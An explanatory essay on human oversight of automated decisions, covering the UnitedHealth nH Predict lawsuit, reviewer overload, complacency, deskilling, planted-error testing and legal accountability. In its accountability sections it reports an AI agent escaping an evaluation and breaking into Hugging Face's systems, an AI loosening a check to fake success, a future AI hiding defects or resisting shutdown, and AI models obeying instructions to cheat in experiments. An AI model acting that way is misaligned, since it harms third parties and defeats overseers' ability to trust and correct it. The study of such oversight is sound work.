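A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 raises these questions about nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home. The plaintiffs include patients' estates. According to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026), they allege that the insurer UnitedHealth Group used AI to improperly deny claims under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of America's public health insurance for older people. Managers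 reportedly gave staff targets for keeping stays close to the algorithm's estimate. UnitedHealth is contesting the case and has said the tool does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the court allowed some of the claims against UnitedHealth to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, and it has also ruled on what evidence the company must produce. The two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2025) lists these claims as breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and says that the parties have agreed on no facts. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that the claims depend on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

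UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering mainly to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over internal records showing whether the algorithm was meant to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360 reported.

In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider group (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group was still revising its formal response in September, when it filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the algorithm took the place of doctors.

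The insurance documents gave formal authority to clinicians, so the dispute is about who had real authority. Targets of the kind reported could have shifted real authority to the algorithm without any change in the rules. Suppose the algorithm estimates a stay of 20 days, and a manager expects staff to stay within 5 per cent of its estimates. A reviewer who thinks the patient needs 30 days can add only one day without missing the target. If she keeps to the target, her review can change the algorithm's estimate very little, however good her judgement is.

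A high rate of agreement would not by itself show that this had happened, since staff would often agree with an accurate algorithm anyway. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often one party overrules the other, but they warn that people may censor themselves when they expect to lose. More useful evidence would be what reviewers thought before they saw the estimate, how often they then departed from it, and what happened to those who did.

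## Human oversight and what wears it down

A bank may find that its officers don't make its loan decisions more accurate and still want to keep them as a safeguard, in case the software fails in a way that no test has covered. Officers can serve this purpose even if they are no better than the software at judging ordinary applications, but only if they would notice such a failure and be able to stop it. Research on human oversight gives reasons to doubt that they would.

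### Checking decisions and watching the system

A loan officer who oversees the software's single outputs, by reading applications it has decided, will notice different failures from a colleague who oversees its overall behaviour, by tracking how many loans it approves, who receives them and how many default.

Suppose the software normally approves about 600 of 1,000 applications a day, and a faulty update raises this to 700. An officer who reads 50 of the files will see about 35 approvals instead of 30. Chance alone would give her 35 or more about one day in ten, so she has little reason to be suspicious. Her colleague, who sees the total, should notice on the first day, because if the mix of applicants is stable, the total will almost never differ from 600 by more than 50. But the officer might spot a set of forged accounts, which would not noticeably change the total. She also needs the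 power to stop a loan, while he needs the power to switch off the software or restore the previous version.

Most of the debate about human oversight is about people checking single outputs. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His criticisms therefore don't automatically apply to people who monitor a whole system.

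### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she understands the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.
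- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which she may not be able to do if she is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to concentrate on.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

An organisation can appear to meet these conditions without doing so. A stop button gives an officer no causal power if it only sends a message to an inbox that nobody reads. An officer whose bonus depends on lending may not want to stop a doubtful loan. Even making her explain her actions can backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a mistake pass because she cannot think of a good explanation.

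Organisations should probably consider time pressure separately, rather than as something that weakens the other conditions for oversight. A bank could give an officer full authority, good training and a clear explanation of every recommendation, but these would not help her much if she had to review 400 a day.

### Green's objection

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or passed laws, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests that they can't do so reliably. The promise of human review also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who was supposed to check it.

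Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that would wrongly accuse 1,000 people of fraud each year. The public objects, so the agency promises that a caseworker will review every accusation. If caseworkers catch 5 per cent of the mistakes, 950 people are still wrongly accused each year. If the agency could not have adopted the software without that promise, the oversight requirement has done more harm than good.

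In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Some legal protections cover only fully automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to mention that a person is involved, whatever that person does.

People's poor record as overseers may be due to poorly designed jobs. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did find automated systems' errors, and others that identify what helps people do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses their four conditions to develop advice on interface design, and argues that people could be more likely to want to oversee a system well if the work were more motivating and satisfying. Organisations can also test their overseers, and Spatola (2026),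 in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends checking whether users can still detect a system's failures after working with it for some time.

This reply weakens the claim that oversight can't work, but not Green's complaint that governments require it without finding out whether it works. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight is effective. The public would then review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He prefers this process to banning algorithms or letting them run unwatched. Oversight that passed a good test would meet part of its requirements.

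Green's argument is most convincing when the algorithm is bad. If the bank's software makes far fewer mistakes than its staff, the bank may have good reason to use it with or without a reviewer, so a promise of review does less to legitimise something harmful. But the promise could still make the directors complacent about rare failures. They might lend more through the software, or put off building a way to shut it down, because they believe an officer would catch anything serious.

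### More work than reviewers can check

AI often increases the amount of work people have to review. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

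| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that developers merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total had also tripled, about nine times as many changes went without human review.

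Yet He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code than to submit a new feature. If weaker review had let through many obvious faults, developers would probably have had to undo or fix more changes.

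These figures can't show that the code was as good as before. The merge rate is the share of changes that get through review, so careless reviewers would raise it. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, so the figures don't count security holes that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. Even if the share of changes that needed undoing stayed at 2 per cent, a company making 3.1 times as many changes would have 3.1 times as many failures to deal with.

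If quality did hold up, the AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have caught, or the human reviewers may never have caught many. In the second case, the company lost little protection when people stopped reviewing. To find out, it could give a random sample of changes a thorough human review and see whether fewer faults appear in them later than in the rest.

He and colleagues studied one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the size of the change may not be typical. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, also found that people were writing fewer comments per line of new code.

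One response to this problem is Amazon's reported rule that a more senior engineer must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Senior engineers are more likely to understand the changes they review, but there are fewer of them. Suppose one reviews the work of five juniors, who each submit ten changes a week. At 20 minutes per change, this takes her about 17 hours a week. If AI doubles the juniors' output, it takes about 33. Unless her manager relieves her of other work or limits how much the juniors submit, she will have to delay changes or read them less carefully.

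### Attention when errors are rare

Reviewers with plenty of time can still stop paying attention. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A loan officer checking very accurate software is in a similar position, since nearly everything she reads is fine.

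Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can become a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness. People may not respond even to an obvious danger. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

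AI agents make the problem worse by repeatedly asking for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. Checking each request for two minutes would take the user over three hours a day, or about 67 hours per harmful request. She may reasonably conclude that careful checking isn't worth it, but her employer would want her to keep checking if a harmful request would delete the company's customer records.

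A reviewer's approvals can also affect how the agent behaves later. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would then approve even more, which would reinforce that style of summary. They do not claim to have observed this.

Some people accept an AI's answer without judging it. The Straits Times reports that two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for this in early 2026. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, describes three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants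 with the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for right answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the pattern.

If p is the share of puzzles the AI gets right, these figures imply that access to it improves accuracy on average when

25 × p > 15 × (1 − p)

or when the AI is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. For someone who just wants to solve puzzles, surrendering to a good AI may be sensible. But a reviewer is there for the cases in which the AI is wrong, and in those cases participants did worse than people who had no AI. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants to check the AI's work, however, so an officer whose job is to look for mistakes might do better.

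*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A reviewer who won't admit she is unsure will not pass the case to someone who knows more. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors later.

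### Losing the skill

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described a problem with leaving people to supervise automatic systems. As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness of the situation decline, so they are least able to take over when they are most needed. For example, a loan officer who has spent five years approving the software's decisions may have to decide 200 applications herself on the day it breaks down.

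Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence on whether AI has this effect. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

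The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the season or another change at the centres may also have had an effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A trial in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not the growth was an adenoma.

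| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Six doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often and two about as often.

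Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be temporary. However, Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though growing experience could have hidden a loss.

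The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry that beginners may never learn to do tasks they have always given to an AI. But theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. Those people may lose skills because they stop practising, while a conscientious reviewer still practises at least part of the task.

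They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show whether people get steadily worse at it. So far, there is stronger evidence that reviewers' attention slips than that they permanently lose their skills.

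### Keeping reviewers independent and in practice

A simple way to keep a reviewer from following the AI is to have her judge the case before she sees its answer. In the medical trials described earlier, kidney specialists who answered first almost never gave up a correct diagnosis, but physicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Judging first may protect a reviewer's independence without making her final answers more accurate.

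This method is also slow, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. At ten minutes per application, an officer could judge about 48 a day instead of 400. The bank could use the method on a random sample, which would at least show how often she disagrees with the software when it hasn't influenced her.

Milder ways of making people stop and think can fail. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in AI-assisted writing. Participants given the version labelled "Assumptions" were the least accurate at evaluating the AI's response. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think about a case for a while before deciding seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, but also makes them less willing to accept the system.

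Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation, so that nobody approves an agent's actions all day. The case for this rests mainly on general research into fatigue. Breaks and rotation require more trained people, and whoever takes over has to find out what the agent has been doing, which may take longer than the break if the task is complicated.

Rotation could include periods of work without AI, much as airline pilots occasionally fly by hand to maintain their skills. No study described here shows how much practice a loan officer would need, but the number of extra mistakes is easy to estimate. In an earlier example, officers made 150 mistakes on 1,000 applications and the software made 82. If the bank gave 50 of the 1,000 to officers to decide unaided, it could expect between three and four extra mistakes. It would also learn how well its staff can still do the job.

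### Asking for fewer approvals

An organisation can also save reviewers' attention by asking for it less often. The agent that made 100 requests a day might need only five approvals if it could read files and run tests freely but had to ask before deleting data or sending money. With the same three hours or so, its user would then have about 40 minutes for each request instead of two. If the agent's steps are reversible, she could also let it finish a piece of work and then review all the changes together.

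The evidence for concentrating people's attention is stronger than for most other remedies. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, the best results came from letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about, and the mammography trials saved reading time without finding fewer cancers. But those studies measured accuracy on ordinary cases, not whether people could stop an AI agent that was about to do something disastrous. Concentrating attention also means that nobody looks at the other 95 requests, so no reviewer will catch a dangerous action that the owner has wrongly classified as harmless.

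Staff could spend some of the time saved watching the system as a whole. The bank might move one officer from reading individual applications to investigating changes in the approval rate, complaints and early missed payments. The officer would still need to stay alert, but would not have to read hundreds of files that are nearly all correct.

### Planting errors

An organisation cannot learn from any of these remedies whether its reviewers would notice a failure. Airports have long tested their security screeners more directly, with software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener notices them, and shows the screener afterwards that they were not real. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output in the same way, and treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

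Suppose a bank officer reads 50 applications a day, and the software makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000. She will see a real mistake about once every 20 working days, so collecting 100 would take about eight years, and the bank might never learn about the ones she missed. If the bank plants one mistake a day among her applications, it will have 100 in about five months, or in two weeks if it does the same with ten officers and pools their results. If the officers catch 60 of the 100, their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

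Planting errors also makes them more common, at about one in every 50 files, which may keep the officer more alert, as Wolfe's experiment suggests. This benefit is less certain than the measurement, because she may learn to spot planted errors and still overlook real ones.

An officer could catch every planted error by rejecting every application, so the bank also has to count how many good applications she rejects. With both figures, it can use the earlier override calculation to estimate whether her review does more good than harm.

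The test takes about 2 per cent of the officer's reading time. Someone must also invent believable mistakes and make sure that the bank never pays out on a planted application. Officers may resent the deception, especially if managers use the results to decide promotions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of serving its purpose. The bank can also plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and one reason for keeping a person was to catch failures that nobody had foreseen. Officers who miss half of the familiar mistakes are unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones, but even a perfect score on the test would not prove that they could catch an unforeseen failure.

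If officers catch only 5 per cent of the planted errors, the bank should not tell customers or regulators that the officers are a safeguard. It could give them fewer files and more time, then test them again. To test the people who monitor the whole system, the bank can also run a deliberately faulty version of the software on old applications and time how long they take to notice and switch it off.

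## Who answers for the decision

Premise 5 of the argument for letting the AI decide alone is that accuracy is the only possible reason to require a person. The usual objection is that somebody must answer for a decision, and software can't. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may want an explanation, compensation or an admission of fault, and there may be no single person who can give her all three.

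### Explanation, liability and blame

Explaining a decision means giving the reasons for it, including what the decision-maker knew at the time. Being liable for a decision means having a legal duty to put right the harm it caused, usually by paying compensation. People deserve blame if they did something wrong that they could have avoided.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a customer because a credit agency has confused her file with a stranger's. A manager can explain the refusal, and the bank may have to compensate her, but if the bank had no reason to doubt the agency, nobody there deserves blame. An officer who approves a loan without opening the file deserves blame even if the borrower repays it in full, leaving no loss for anyone to be liable for.

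Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It doesn't require that anyone deserve blame. An AI can produce an explanation, though not always a true one, but it can't bear consequences. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) compares an AI with a scientist who might loosen a check to make a failed simulation look successful. She has a reason not to, because she knows it could damage her career. An AI that does the same has no career to protect, although engineers can retrain it or switch it off.

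DeBardeleben considers whether future systems might care about their reputation or continued operation, so that penalties could deter them. But he says such a system might also hide its defects or resist being switched off. For now, the people and organisations around an AI have to answer for what it does.

### Answering for the choice to delegate

Some people conclude that an AI should never make an important decision. Their argument has two premises:

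1. Every consequential decision needs someone who answers for it.
2. An AI cannot answer for a decision.

Therefore a person must make every consequential decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. It also needs the assumption that only the decision-maker can answer for a decision, and organisations don't work that way. A bank is liable for loans that its directors never saw, and the directors have to explain the lending policy that produced them. If the directors let software decide loans under $20,000, they can answer for that choice by explaining why they trusted the software, what limits they set and what they did when it went wrong, and the bank can compensate anyone harmed.

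If an organisation had to account for a decision made by AI, saying that it bought the most accurate software would be a poor explanation. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for a better standard in American administrative law, which deals with legislatures that hand decisions to agencies more expert than themselves. Congress has to give an agency a principle to guide it. The agency has to consider the evidence on record, give its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards, and often let the public comment before it makes a rule. A court can check whether the agency did these things even if the judges can't tell whether its technical conclusion was right.

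The bank's directors could similarly write down which loans the software may decide and what it should aim for, keep the evidence it used, and let an outsider examine both. Finding out the software's true reasons is harder, because a language model's account of its reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's internal workings will eventually show more about its reasons than courts can learn about an official's. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about using AI to govern AI.

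The best reply is that people may be entitled to have a person judge their case, whoever answers for the system. The bank's software treats an applicant as one of many people with similar records, 17 per cent of whom default. She might object that she has never missed a payment and that other people's defaults are no reason to refuse her. A person could listen to this and decide whether the bank's reasons apply to her, and she may feel that the bank owes her this before it turns her down.

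This reply is strong in a criminal court. A judge who sentences an offender predicts whether he will reoffend, and also condemns the crime or shows mercy on behalf of other people. It is hard to see how software could condemn or show mercy on their behalf, however accurate its predictions.

The reply is weaker for most loans. A loan officer also generalises about applicants, perhaps assuming that self-employed people are risky, and if she has 72 seconds for each file she can't listen to anyone. Accuracy matters to the applicants too. If officers wrongly refuse 15 of every 100 good applicants and the software refuses 5, a right to have a person decide every case would mean that ten more of them are refused. Many people would probably prefer the software if someone would hear them after a refusal. For loans, the claim to a person's judgement therefore supports a right of appeal more than having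 an officer decide every application.

### How responsibility goes missing

Someone could answer for the choice to delegate, but possibly no one will. Three terms describe ways responsibility can disappear or fall on the wrong person.

A **responsibility gap** arises when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. Society would then have to either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as the claim that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

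In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that it carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days and that no human directed each one, so nobody could have predicted its exact route. But OpenAI had told the agent to attack software, made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. A company can foresee that an agent trying to break into computers may break into the wrong ones, just as the owner of an aggressive dog can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom.

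The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggests, because people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict exactly what would go wrong. There might still be nobody to blame if a careful organisation's system did something that nobody had reason to expect. The law could make the organisation pay anyway, since liability doesn't always require blame.

A **moral crumple zone** is a person who is blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by letting the blame fall on the nearest human operator.

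One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted, and two weeks later the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a headline.

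The operators did make the accident worse, so the term shouldn't imply that they were blameless. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators were a crumple zone because their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. Whether the same is true of a loan officer depends on what she could see, how much time she had and whether she could have stopped the loan. If she had to approve 400 recommendations a day, she could be blamed for signing a bad one, but her signature wouldn't be evidence that she had controlled the decision.

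An **accountability sink** is an arrangement that stops complaints from reaching anyone who can act on them. The writer Dan Davies introduced the term in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes his definition, which requires a sink to prevent the people affected by a decision from influencing how the system operates. It also quotes his "fundamental law", that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

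Davies's most extreme example is from 1999, when the Dutch airline KLM found that a shipment of 440 pet squirrels had travelled without the right paperwork. New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) recounts that airport staff threw them into an industrial shredder, in line with process but against all logic. The staff could see that the animals were alive but may have had no authority to depart from the procedure, and the people who could have changed it were not there to see the result. On the day, this fitted the definition of an accountability sink, but the sink was imperfect because the public found out and KLM apologised.

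Davies, in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, says that managers create some accountability sinks deliberately to protect themselves, while others are a by-product of making decisions at scale. The difference affects the remedy. If a bank's managers bought software so they could tell angry customers "the computer decided", a regulator may have to punish them. If they never thought about who would handle complaints, the bank may only need to give someone that job.

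### Whether responsibility changes behaviour

Who answers for a decision matters more if it affects what people do, as well as whom to blame afterwards. One reason to think it does is that people become less honest when they can leave the dishonest part to a machine.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could profit by claiming higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Those who delegated instructed the machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. The table shows approximate results from the first experiment, which had 597 participants. A second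 experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced similar figures.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | 75% |
| Chose example data for a machine | 50% |
| Set a goal for a machine | 15% |

Nobody could check an individual's rolls, so fear of punishment can't explain the difference. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. But people may not treat machines worse than they treat subordinates. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask AI agents to cheat more on the die rolls than they asked human agents to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted AI agents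 to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent, a small difference.

The agents differed much more. People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they gave up money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die-roll experiment. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI may therefore lose people who would have refused a bad order.

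In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed directly after the participant's instructions, worked better than general reminders about honesty. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. A die roll worth a few cents is also very different from a bank's lending. Even so, a director who tells a debt-collection agent only to maximise the money it recovers can later say that she never told it to threaten anyone. If she has to write down and sign what the agent may and may not do, it is harder for her to avoid responsibility.

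### The radiologist's bind

Being answerable can also make people worse at checking AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a patient's brain bleed. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

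Half of the jurors still find against a radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong reading, and about three-quarters find against one who rejects a correct reading. Jurors also see only cases that ended badly, because nobody sues a radiologist for correctly dismissing a false alarm.

The figures suggest that she might order more tests. Suppose that without AI she would send a patient home if she put the chance of a bleed at 4 per cent or less. If an AI has flagged the scan and she turns out to be wrong, a jury is about a third more likely to find against her than if she had worked without AI. To keep her legal risk the same, she would have to lower that limit to 3 per cent and order more tests for patients above it. This assumes that patients would be equally likely to sue with or without AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow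 lowers medical liability perception* that further tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone bears the cost.

The same article reports a follow-up experiment, published in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors. An AI had correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist had wrongly found it normal. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when she had also read it beforehand. The extra reading didn't help the patient, but it gave jurors evidence that she had formed her own judgement.

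Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also helps the radiologist. In the earlier experiment, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, some participants were told what share of the AI's normal results were wrong. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people otherwise assume an AI gets everything right.

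Following an AI's advice may be legally safer for doctors than lawyers expected. Lawyers had worried that a doctor who followed unusual advice would be liable for departing from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 Americans. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after an AI recommended a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

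| AI's advice and doctor's response | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to how harshly they judged her, although the researchers could rule out only medium or larger effects. So if the AI recommends the usual treatment, following it is the safer choice. If it recommends something unusual, she can decide on the merits without either choice looking much worse to a court.

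People reading a short description online don't hear opposing lawyers or discuss the case with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. But the belief that courts will punish disagreement is enough to make a professional defer to the software, even if it is mistaken. A bank that disciplines officers for wrongly overruling the software, but never for wrongly agreeing with it, will teach them to agree. Its officers would then answer for the software's decisions but no longer act as a check on them.

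### Whether a signature is enough for the law

If the law requires a person to take part in a decision, the organisation will want to know how much that person has to do. Sometimes the organisation is liable for what its system did whether or not anyone approved it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but then learned that the airline did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

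Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

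The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the decision doesn't settle whether a company that had taken such care would be liable. In a message to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, it is hard to dispute the decision's main point that a company that would be liable for a mistake on a web page shouldn't escape liability because software wrote the sentence.

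Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In many cases, European law therefore allows software to decide first and a human reviewer to reconsider afterwards.

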